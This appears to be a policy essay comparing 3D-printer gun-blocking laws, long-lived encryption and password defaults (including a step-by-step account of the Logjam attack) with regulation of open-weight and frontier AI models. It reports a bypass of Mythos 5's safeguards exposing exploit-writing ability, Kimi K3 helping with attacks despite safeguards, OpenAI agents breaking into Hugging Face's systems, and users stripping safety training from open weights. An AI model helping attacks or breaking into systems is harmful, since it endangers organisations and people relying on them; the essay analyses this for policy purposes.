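A 3D printer builds an object in layers from a digital design, and some people use one to make guns without serial numbers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *In California and New York, a push to take aim at guns* (2026), police reported about 1,600 privately made crime guns to the federal government in 2017 and close to 27,500 in 2023. The figures don't show how many of these guns were 3D-printed.

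In 2025 Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, wrote to 3D printer manufacturers, including Bambu Lab and Creality, asking them to detect and block gun designs. All3DP says nothing came of it. The central banks had offered manufacturers a finished product, but Bragg's request would have required the companies to find or develop one.

In May 2026, New York became the first state to pass a law on the subject. It requires software that compares each design with a library of gun parts and rejects close matches. The requirement will start in 2029 at the earliest, and later if an expert panel decides that the technology isn't ready.

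California's governor signed a similar bill, AB 2047, on 26 September 2026, but its main requirement may never take effect. *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026) explains that the state must wait for ASTM International, a private standards body, to publish a standard for blocking technology. The state's Department of Justice must then decide whether the standard shows blocking is feasible. If so, the department has up to two years to issue rules, and the restriction on sales begins a year after that.

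Earlier drafts of the 3D printer bills aimed to stop determined users. A Washington State bill required blocking that "a user with significant technical skill" could not defeat, according to Fabbaloo's *Washington Bill Would Require Weapon-Blocking Software in 3D Printers*. California's bill once had a similar test. By June, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047* (2026), it required only that the technology "substantially reduce the likelihood" of foreseeable evasion, and it barred regulators from demanding perfection. Legislators seem to have started aiming at casual users, which is reasonable if there are enough of them. An EFF post, *We Can Still Stop California's 3D Printer Surveillance Scheme*, offers a less fair reading, that legislators had dropped the pretence that the technology would work.

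There is some evidence that casual gunmakers exist. In ABC7 New York's *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns* (2026), Bragg said that young people had gone from watching video-game clips on YouTube to watching instructions for printing a gun in a few clicks. Some of them might have given up if the printer had blocked the job. *Printing Violence* (2025), a report by Everytown, the gun-control group that sponsored the California bill, describes a 14-year-old in Detroit who was running a gun-printing business from home. Because he had customers, he had more reason to find a way around a block.

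### Does the banknote precedent fit?

Bragg defends New York's law by pointing out that commercial printers don't print US currency. Schneier (2026) argues in *3D Printer Surveillance* that such laws won't work because they try to stop general-purpose computers from doing specific things. That objection seems too broad, since Photoshop runs on general-purpose computers and its banknote detector stops people who don't look for an alternative.

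The objections specific to 3D printing are stronger. EFF points out that a banknote is a fixed design, whereas banning objects by function requires a list that keeps growing. Central banks can put a mark in their notes for software to detect, but people who design guns don't want to mark their files. The software would have to judge from shape alone, and Weinberg says that the switch for a gun's safety catch looks much like a switch for a door.

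False alarms would therefore be far more common than with money. The Los Angeles Times reports that there are more than three million 3D printers in the world. Nobody yet knows what the error rate would be, but if each printer did one job a week and the software wrongly refused one job in a thousand, it would block 156,000 lawful jobs a year. A higher error rate might be tolerable than with money, because stopping a gun from being printed could prevent much more harm than stopping a fake $20 note.

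The 3D printer industry is different too. Weinberg explains that desktop 3D printers descend from open-source designs, that most run open-source software, and that people can build their own. An update to that software could remove the block even for users who hadn't asked for this. A state can still regulate the companies that sell finished printers, as the FAA did with drone makers through Remote ID, and the June version of California's bill allowed for designs compatible with open-source software. The Free Software Foundation and the Software Freedom Conservancy are still listed as opponents of the bill in the Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2047* (2026).

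EFF also warns that companies could use the same technology to block copies of toys or spare parts. Once every printer checks designs against a list, adding another kind of object to it is fairly easy. Banknote detection carries less of this risk because it looks for a mark that central banks put on their own notes.

On the whole, the banknote precedent supports a narrower rule than the one Bragg describes. A few gun files are very popular. Everytown found one pistol design that had more than 15,000 downloads, according to the site hosting it. Blocking close copies of such files on the best-selling 3D printers might stop some casual users without many false alarms. Recognising any gun part on any 3D printer is a much harder task, with no parallel in the banknote system.

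Engineers disagree about whether good recognition is even possible. An employee of Physna, which develops shape-matching software, told the Los Angeles Times that the technology is ready. *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* (Stevenson, 2026) says that the technology can never work and that ASTM will therefore never publish a standard. If ASTM has not published a standard by 1 July 2029, California's Department of Justice can stop checking for one.

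## How default settings outlast the rules that created them

Photoshop still checks for banknotes more than twenty years after Adobe added the feature, although no law seems to require it. A default can also outlast the rule that produced it. For example, American companies built weak encryption for export in the 1990s, and thousands of websites still accepted it in 2015, by which time it had become cheap to break.

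### Why people leave defaults alone

Many users never change a setting, even when they would prefer another. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues measured this in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026) with 2,354 American desktop computer users, almost all of whom searched with Google. They offered one group $10 to make Microsoft's Bing their default search engine for two days, and 81% of the Google users accepted. After that, they got no further payment or instructions. Bing's share among those who had accepted was still 66% after a week and 46% after two months.

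Inertia explains only part of this. Of the people who kept using Bing, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or been too lazy, but 38% said they preferred it. Few of them would have discovered that preference on their own, because only 1.2% of another group of Google users chose Bing when asked to pick a search engine. The participants were paid survey takers choosing between two similar products. The researchers estimate that the typical user of Google's Chrome browser would need to be paid only $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, so people may abandon a more annoying default much faster.

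Companies have further reasons to keep a default. Their products have to work with other people's, and a website that stops accepting an old method of encryption may lose visitors whose equipment supports nothing newer. The site's owner often can't tell how many visitors that would be, while leaving the old method on has no immediate downside. Programmers also copy settings that already work from established software, because doing so saves time and seems unlikely to get them blamed.

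A large supplier can change a default for thousands of customers without any of them making a decision. In *Mind the Gap*, Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned a million web domains for post-quantum encryption, which should withstand future quantum computers. By March 2026, about half of the sites that answered used it by default. Cloudflare and Fastly, which deliver websites for their owners, accounted for nearly 70% of that adoption.

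Government timetables made little visible difference. Adoption averaged 32% in places that aim to finish the change by 2030 or 2031 and 46% in places with later targets. Among Cloudflare's customers, it was about 94% in both groups. The deadlines are still years away, so these figures are not yet a fair test of the policies, but they show how much one supplier's choice can matter.

### Export-grade encryption after 2000

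When a browser connects to a secure website, it sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, and the site's server picks one. To comply with American export limits, the designers of this system included deliberately weak "export-grade" methods. One limited a crucial prime number to 512 bits. That figure can't be compared directly with the 40-bit and 56-bit keys that the export rules also mentioned, because an attacker can break a 512-bit prime without trying every possibility.

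Most export limits ended in January 2000, but this did not require anyone to remove the weak methods. Bhargavan says in his slides *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that the 512-bit method became officially obsolete that year.

Fifteen years later, many servers still accepted the 512-bit method. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) reports a March 2015 scan of 539,000 secure websites among the million most popular domains, in which 8.4%, or about 45,100, still accepted it. The share was higher, at 14.8%, among servers that pass encrypted mail to one another, according to the project's website (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015).

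Up-to-date browsers never requested export-grade encryption, so a site's owner might have thought it harmless to leave it enabled. But in an attack the researchers called Logjam, someone who controlled a point between the browser and the server, such as a Wi-Fi router, could make the server use it anyway.

1. The browser sends its list of strong methods. The attacker replaces the list with a request for the export-grade one.
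2. The server agrees and sends back a signed message containing a 512-bit prime.
3. The signature doesn't cover the name of the method, so the attacker can tell the browser that the server chose a strong one. The browser accepts the short prime.
4. The attacker works out the secret key for the connection and can then read or change everything that passes over it.

The last step had to be quick because browsers give up on a connection that takes too long. The attacker could finish in time only because so many servers used the same prime.

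### Why sharing a prime matters

The method that Logjam attacks is called Diffie-Hellman key exchange, after Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman. It lets two computers agree on a secret while an eavesdropper listens. Suppose they publicly choose the prime 29 and the number 2. The browser picks a secret number, 5, calculates $2^5 = 32$, divides by 29 and sends the remainder, 3. The server picks 8, calculates $2^8 = 256$ and sends the remainder, 24. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret and again takes the remainder:

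$$24^5 \bmod 29 = 3^8 \bmod 29 = 7$$

Both now have the number 7, which neither of them sent. An eavesdropper who saw only 29, 2, 3 and 24 has to work out which power of 2 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 29.

With a prime as small as 29, that is easy, because the eavesdropper can write out the remainders for all 28 powers of 2 and look up the answer. The table takes some work to make, but it depends only on the numbers 29 and 2, so the eavesdropper can reuse it to break every later conversation that uses them.

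A 512-bit prime has about 155 digits, so a complete table for it would be too long for anyone to write out. But the number field sieve makes a similar saving by first building a database that depends only on the prime, then using it to find any particular secret quickly. Adrian and colleagues ran the first stage on two primes, taking a week for each and using the idle time of 2,000 to 3,000 processor cores for part of the work. They could then break a connection in a median of 70 seconds, and they had ways to keep some browsers waiting that long.

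Of the vulnerable sites, 92.3% used one of those two primes. Many versions of Apache, a widely used web server program, had one of them built in, and 82% of the vulnerable sites used it. The other was the default in an encryption module called mod_ssl. The first stage took two weeks because the sites shared primes, but it would have taken about 800 years on the same computers if each of the roughly 41,600 sites had used its own.

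The export rules explain why the primes were short, but not why programs shared them. Finding a suitable prime takes some computation, so programmers reused ones that others had published, and most saw no danger in it. They also reused 1,024-bit primes, which no export rule had imposed, so defaults can evidently last without a law behind them. Adrian and colleagues estimated that breaking one popular 1,024-bit prime would let an eavesdropper decrypt connections to 17.9% of popular secure sites, and that the hardware might cost a government about $13 million.

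The 8.4% figure counts sites that were vulnerable, whether or not anyone attacked them. *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015) describes a serious case, an online state election in Australia that relied on a server vulnerable to Logjam. One of its authors had helped develop the attack and knew during the voting that it could compromise any voter's session. The researchers could not say so publicly because browser makers were still preparing fixes.

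### Other weak ciphers that survived

Another team had announced a similar attack, FREAK, in March 2015. It targeted RSA, a different way of agreeing on a key, and relied on a programming error. CERT/CC's *SSL/TLS implementations accept export-grade RSA keys (FREAK attack)* (2015) explains that some programs accepted a 512-bit key even when they had not requested one.

Experts had not been very worried about export-grade RSA because they believed that almost no servers still offered it, according to *Attack of the week* (2015), a post by the cryptographer Matthew Green. But Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reports that more than a third of sites with trusted certificates were vulnerable. By then, an attacker could break a 512-bit key within hours for as little as $100, according to Feisty Duck, a publisher of security guides.

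DROWN followed in March 2016. It exploited servers that still supported SSLv2, a version of web encryption that its designers introduced and abandoned in 1995, according to *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016). An attacker could use the old version to decrypt connections made with a newer one if both relied on the same RSA key. *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*, a talk by the cryptographer Nadia Heninger, reports that 25% of popular sites were vulnerable to DROWN, compared with 10% for FREAK and 8% for Logjam.

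Export rules also weakened some radio encryption. GEA-1, which protected data on early mobile phone networks, nominally had a 64-bit key. In 2021 Christof Beierle and colleagues showed that its design reduced the real strength to 40 bits, and that this was very unlikely to have happened by chance. Phones were supposed to stop supporting GEA-1 in 2013, but the researchers still found it in several recent models.

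TETRA is a radio standard for police forces, ports, railways and similar users. In 2023 the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue revealed that one of its ciphers, TEA1, cut an 80-bit key to 32 bits, leaving about 4.3 billion possibilities, which an ordinary computer can try in minutes. ETSI, the European standards body responsible for TEA1, attributed the cipher's limited strength to export controls. TETRA's users were less likely than website owners to notice the problem because its ciphers were secret.

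### What has been fixed

Browser makers dealt with most of the Logjam problem in their own software. After the researchers disclosed the attack in May 2015, the main browsers began to reject short primes, and Chrome later dropped this form of Diffie-Hellman altogether. A few companies could thus protect most web users without waiting for 45,100 website owners to act. In TLS 1.3, the current version of the web encryption standard, the server's signature also covers the choice of method, so an attacker can no longer misreport it.

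Servers and devices have been slower to change. Bhargavan says that fixes were surprisingly hard to deploy because many programs had the primes written into their code and some hardware was difficult to update. *An Empirical Analysis of HTTPS Configuration Security* (2021) graded websites on their settings and found that 29% of those with the lowest grade had insecure ciphers. At least 80% of that group, or at least 23% of all the lowest-graded sites, still supported export-grade ciphers. This share can't be compared with the 8.4% from 2015, which covered both well and poorly configured sites.

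Websites often support new and obsolete encryption methods at the same time. Among sites managed by the same large providers, Wickramasinghe and colleagues found that 73.6% of those with post-quantum encryption also offered at least one obsolete method, compared with 49.9% of those without it. The large providers want their customers' sites to work for every visitor, so they add new methods early but are slow to remove old ones.

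### Laws against shared passwords

Some rules have made safer default settings common. Manufacturers of Internet-connected cameras and routers used to give every unit of a model the same password, which anyone could look up. *IDIoT* (2017) cites a 2010 scan in which 13% of the devices that responded, about 540,000, were vulnerable because of default passwords. In 2016 the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices, used cameras with such passwords to disrupt major Internet services.

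For years, the main official remedy for default passwords was to advise owners to change them. *Easier Said Than Done* (2023) collects such instructions from the British, American and Dutch governments. In *Am I Just Dumb?* (2026), van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues gave similar advice to 28 people in the Netherlands and watched them try to follow it on bestselling devices. In 33 of 84 attempts, the participants found no password setting. In another 50, they found the password for their online account with the manufacturer, a password that doesn't control the device itself, and in 49 of those they thought they had followed the advice.

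Since January 2020, California law has made manufacturers, rather than users, responsible for preventing shared default passwords. A connected device that people can log in to from outside their home network must have either a password unique to that unit or a setup process that makes the owner create one. *Best Practices for IoT Security* (2020) describes the requirement as fairly easy for manufacturers to meet. Britain has banned shared default passwords since 29 April 2024, with fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. PYMNTS reports that Australia has adopted very similar rules.

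These are market-access rules, and most of the companies they affect are foreign. *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a study for Britain's science and technology ministry (DSIT), identified 1,024 connected products on sale in the country, only about 15% of them from British companies.

The same study has the best figures on compliance, but they were collected just before the law took effect in April 2024. Of 33 manufacturers surveyed, 17 already met the password rule for all their products, and 28 thought they were likely to meet it by the deadline. A separate check of public information on 70 companies found 32 that complied at least partly. The survey probably overstates compliance, because it reached fewer than a tenth of the 394 manufacturers on the researchers' list, and some refused to take part for fear of revealing violations. There don't seem to be comparable figures from after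 the law took effect.

There is some evidence that products sold elsewhere have the safer default too. Van Harten and colleagues bought their six devices in the Netherlands, where neither law applies, and found no shared factory password on any of them. One, an HP printer, had a factory-set code unique to that unit. A company that sells the same camera in many countries saves money by making one version, so a strict rule in a large market can change the product sold everywhere. In the 1990s, the same saving led American software companies to sell weak encryption at home as well as abroad.

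Six popular devices are a small sample, and cheaper brands may differ. Many manufacturers had also abandoned shared passwords before the British law. In a 2019 study that van Harten and colleagues cite, only 4.7% of 170 devices had manuals that mentioned a default password, though a manual may omit one that exists. Manufacturers in the British study also said they might send non-compliant stock to other countries, which suggests that the law shifted some of the problem abroad.

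Both laws are still in force, so nobody yet knows whether unique passwords would outlast them. They probably would at large companies, which have already changed their production lines to print a different code on each label. A small manufacturer competing on price would have more reason to go back to shared passwords.

### Good and bad defaults last for the same reasons

Default settings can outlast bad rules as well as good ones, because changing them takes effort. A busy website owner leaves weak export-grade encryption enabled, just as a busy camera owner keeps a strong factory password. Anyone who defends a rule because its effects will last therefore also has to show that those effects are good.

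Default settings also have to remain safe over time. Adrian and colleagues say that the 512-bit limit was meant to let only the National Security Agency break the encryption. As computers and algorithms improved, anyone with modest resources could break it too, so the default became more harmful each year without anyone changing it. A unique password doesn't deteriorate this way if it is hard to guess.

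A government that ends a rule may therefore also need to remove the default settings it created. In 2000, American officials could have set a deadline for software to stop accepting export-grade encryption. This would have cut off some people with old browsers, but they would have had years to update, and the weak encryption protected them poorly anyway.

### Defaults that give way

A default is under more strain when most users strongly want to change it. Let $w$ be the share of users who want a different setting and $i$ the share of those who never get round to changing it. The share who keep the default is

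$$K = 1 - w(1 - i)$$

Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34% of users are persistently inattentive to their choice of search engine. If 90% of users wanted to switch and 34% of those never did, about 41% of all users would keep the default. In the researchers' simulation, making Bing the default in every browser would raise its market share by 39 percentage points and leave the average user worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people would keep using Bing despite strongly preferring Google.

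That estimate depends on a default that people can ignore. Bing still returns results, so a user may not think about the setting for months. People notice at once when a drone won't take off or an AI model refuses a request. If only 5% of those who wanted to change such a default failed to, the share keeping it would fall from 41% to about 15%. Defaults that work unnoticed should therefore last much longer than those that stop people from doing what they want. This also applies to harmful defaults. Hardly anyone who visited a website in 2015 could have noticed that its server accepted 512-bit primes.

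Competitors can displace a default when customers notice the difference and care about it. The banks that chose Brokat wanted stronger encryption than American browsers offered, and the teenagers who chose Puff Bar preferred mango to tobacco flavor.

Even then, the follower might replace the default only for its own customers. Brokat gave its bank customers strong encryption in the 1990s, but this did not remove the 512-bit prime from other companies' copies of Apache.

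## How far the precedents apply to AI models

Strong encryption took most of the 1990s to reach everyday software, and generic drug makers often have to wait for a patent to expire. In AI, the best downloadable models usually match the best closed models of a few months earlier. This difference in speed is one of several that affect how much a government can learn about AI from the older cases.

### The lag in late 2026

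In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones, on average, since January. The gap was 8 points on an index that combines many tests, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, calculated a gap of 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch's.

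*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives newer figures. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

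For hacking, the lag seems to be longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates it at four to seven months, based on tests of two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The lag was six to ten months for the open models AISI tested in 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that range for a later Z.ai model, GLM-5.3. This doesn't show that the lag has grown again, because Barry used Epoch's cyber index and AISI used its own tests.

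DeepSeek V4-Pro's measured lag behind closed models depends a good deal on the test. On AISI's set of 70 short tasks, it did about as well as a closed model released five months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it did worse than one released seven months earlier. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that it was about eight months behind overall.

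Raschka also points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. A leader may therefore know about a dangerous capability for longer than the published lag suggests.

### The controls of June 2026

The licence requirement in the Commerce Department's letter of 12 June covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, and it led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The requirement lasted 18 days. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, says it reportedly followed a warning from another American company. Researchers had found a way past the models' safeguards, which gave access to the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

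The legal basis was new. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had treated the use of software on a remote server as outside export law, and a bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress. The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but it applied to foreigners everywhere. A customer with employees in Canada sued, partly on the grounds that the department had exceeded its authority.

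On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted all the controls four days later. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic doesn't meet these commitments or if circumstances change.

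Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, think that denying access to American models is a mistake. They note that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and promoted it as usable across any border. They also cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, where Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. They argue that since June every foreign customer has known that Washington can cut off an American model overnight. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* accepts that export controls may gain time but says they can no longer determine who leads in AI.

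The release of GLM-5.2 is weaker evidence than it looks. Z.ai must have trained the model before the order, so the order could have changed how Z.ai advertised the model but hardly the model itself. GLM-5.2 was also no substitute for Mythos 5. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

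Neither essay mentions the encryption controls of the 1990s, and Vermeer had already advised caution about that precedent in 2024. But both essays make an argument the software industry made then, that American restrictions send foreign customers to foreign suppliers. The encryption case partly supports this argument, since German banks did turn to Brokat. The best reply is that Brokat's product did what the American export versions could not, while no foreign company was known to offer an equal to Mythos 5 in June 2026. The government also had more control over the product than it had over PGP, which nobody could have taken back, because Anthropic ran its models as a service and could switch them off worldwide.

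That reply gets weaker with time. Less than five months after the order, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher than Fable 5 on the index that Raschka used. If the controls had still been in force in November, they would have kept foreigners from using Fable 5 when a higher-scoring model was free. But the index measures general ability, and open models are further behind in hacking, so controls on Mythos 5 might have stayed useful for longer.

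### Five comparisons

Generic drugs are the closest precedent for followers that depend on the leader. A generic maker needs the original company's trial results and the FDA's approval. A company can publish an open-weight model without either, though it may have distilled a leader's model. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi thinks Moonshot did so to some extent. Distillation can give a follower an ability without the leader's findings about that ability's dangers. Some followers do need approval. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that China requires a security assessment and a filing before any public AI service starts. But the follower's own government gives that approval, and it has no duty to pass on American warnings. AI also has no established equivalent of the bioequivalence test. AISI took a step towards one when it found that GLM-5.2 hacks about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, but it says this finding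 supports no conclusions about other abilities.

Advanced chips resemble drug precursors, because developers need them and a few lawful companies supply them. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). If that is true, Moonshot found another source, as methamphetamine producers repeatedly did. The comparison fails because a laboratory uses up its ephedrine with each batch, while the same chips can train many models. Once a model's weights are public, nobody needs to train it again, but running it can still take a lot of hardware. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla lists at least 64 specialised chips for serving it. Most people therefore can't run it themselves, but they can pay a company that does. Graylin and Rosenwasser point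 out that China's lag shrank during three years of chip controls, though it might have shrunk faster without them.

CFC-11 is the closest precedent for detection from outside. A public model is easier to examine than a hidden factory, and UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. They found it well below the newest leading models at hacking, and The Decoder reports that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. But these tests show only what a model can do, while the monitoring stations detected the CFC-11 producers' actual activity. Someone running a private copy of a model produces no signal that anyone can measure. Outsiders also can't test a model they have no access to, or check most of what a company says about its training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted in October that nobody outside Moonshot could verify its figures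 for that model until the weights came out.

Nobody knows whether casual or determined users will do more harm with AI. Banknote detection is the closest precedent, but a casual counterfeiter can do only limited harm, whereas a very capable model might let a casual user do serious damage. In AISI's test on a well-defended simulated network, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the protected research systems in a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI gave the model a goal but no instructions for reaching it. The test had important limits because AISI had disabled the model's safeguards and the network had no human defenders. But if an open-weight model could do the same to real companies, safeguards that stop casual users would matter more than they do for banknotes and would be harder to keep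 in place.

Open-source drone software is the closest precedent for followers that adopt a leader's defaults, because its developers added support for Remote ID. Moonshot says it removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights, Constantin reports. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the published version solved 81% of the tasks and a version without the cuts solved 90.5%. The older Kimi K3 solved 33.3%, so the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over that model. Users can also undo a safeguard in private, whereas a drone without Remote ID has to fly where others can see it. There don't seem to be any published measurements of how much open-model use involves versions with the safety training removed. Just Security counts more than 200,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen but doesn't separate those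 with weaker safeguards from those adapted to, say, another language.

### Copies that nobody can recall

In several of the older cases, companies could correct a mistake after the product was in use. Drug companies recalled valsartan, browser makers blocked Logjam with an update, and DJI could change its drones' flight limits remotely. A company that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up this ability. AISI points out that it also can no longer monitor everyone who uses the model or ban particular users.

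Like a released AI model, PGP could be copied freely, but encryption mainly protects messages, while a model that is good at hacking can help someone break into a hospital's computer systems. CFC-11 is another partial precedent, since old foam keeps leaking the gas after production stops. But the foam eventually runs out of gas, whereas copying a model leaves the original intact.

Any review therefore has to happen before publication, as it did with the H5N1 papers. Releasing a dangerous model is a worse mistake than delaying a harmless one for a month, because the release can't be reversed. This is a good argument for a short period of testing before weights are released, at least for the most capable models. It is a much weaker argument for withholding them indefinitely, because a follower elsewhere can publish a comparable model without asking permission.

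Permanence also has benefits. Someone who had downloaded a model before 12 June could keep using it whatever the US government decided. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the American power to shut off access a "kill switch". According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the AI platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. A defender who depends on a closed model could lose access to it during an attack.

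A published model could become less harmful over time, because its weights don't change by themselves and defenders can repair the flaws it can exploit. Export-grade encryption, by contrast, became more harmful as computers improved. But the harm from a model will only fall this way if defenders make the repairs. The Next Web quotes Papadatos, a critic of open releases, as saying that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Attackers can also train a model further or give it better tools.

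Regulators keep some influence after a model is published because of the hardware needed to run it. Tom's Hardware reports that the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leading model on Mozilla's chart, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Someone who wants to run a model privately is therefore more than four months behind. Most people who want to use the largest open models need a hosting company, so regulating hosts would affect casual users but not a well-funded gang or a foreign army with its own servers.

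### A leader that keeps moving

Generic makers copy a drug that stays the same, and CFC-11 made in 2015 was identical to CFC-11 made in 1985. Encryption keys eventually become so long that nobody can try every possible key, and making them longer then adds little. AI models have not reached a point where further improvement adds so little. Help Net Security reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's defended network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

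Each new ability of this kind starts a new lag. Followers may have caught up with what the leaders could do in the spring but still lack what the leaders learned to do in the autumn. AISI warned in July that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag did not predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. The number of months can also be misleading. thezvi guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind, a shorter lag than that of earlier open models, but added that "the months are denser now", meaning that more progress happens in each one.

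For defenders, this turns preparation into a continuous job. Suppose that the leaders reach a new dangerous capability every three months, that followers match each one $L$ months later, and that a single team needs four months to prepare for each. If the first capability appears in month 0, the team finishes work on capability number $n$ in month $4n$, and followers offer it in month $3(n-1) + L$. The team is ready in time if

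$$4n \le 3(n-1) + L, \quad \text{or} \quad n \le L - 3$$

With a six-month lag, the team is ready for the first three capabilities and late for every one after that. With a nine-month lag, it is ready for the first six and late after that. A longer lag therefore postpones the problem, but only faster work or a second team solves it. These numbers are invented, and defences against one capability may also work against the next, which would make the job easier. But the example shows why a rule that only delays followers can succeed several times and then fail.

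Rules that name specific models also become obsolete when a new model takes the lead. The June order named two models. By December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's ranking, and a licence requirement for Fable 5 would not have covered it. A rule that covers whichever model is most capable at the time avoids this problem, but it stops covering older models that may still be dangerous.

### Access, testing, reporting and security

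The lag between leading developers and their followers matters most for rules that restrict access, because these can protect people only until an equivalent model is available elsewhere. The usefulness of testing rules depends more on how closely followers' models resemble the leader's, and that of reporting rules on whether anyone acts on the reports. Requiring developers to protect their model weights from theft helps preserve the lag, because anyone who steals the weights gets the leader's model without having to develop an equivalent.

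Graylin and Rosenwasser similarly oppose denying foreigners access to American models but want stronger rules at home. They argue that the United States would not be alone in having such rules. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess risks, test for misuse and report incidents. California has had a law on frontier AI safety since January 2026. The US government's pre-release review, which can last up to 30 days, is voluntary.

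Chinese developers had filed more than 700 models with the authorities by the end of 2025 while continuing to catch up with the leaders. This is fair evidence against the claim that any review before release will make a country fall behind in AI. It is weaker evidence about the effects of requiring safety tests, because China's assessments also serve to control content, and a model could pass them and still be very good at hacking.

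The June episode began with a restriction on access and ended with duties to look for risks and report misuse. Those duties extend to Anthropic's future models, so they don't become obsolete when a competitor matches Fable 5, but they apply only to Anthropic.

Testing the leading models can still help people prepare for those that catch up. In December 2026, after AISI published its results on the two Astra models, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments. No open-weight model was known to have broken into the same network by then. The same advice will apply if one does, though AISI will have to test that model separately to find out whether it can.
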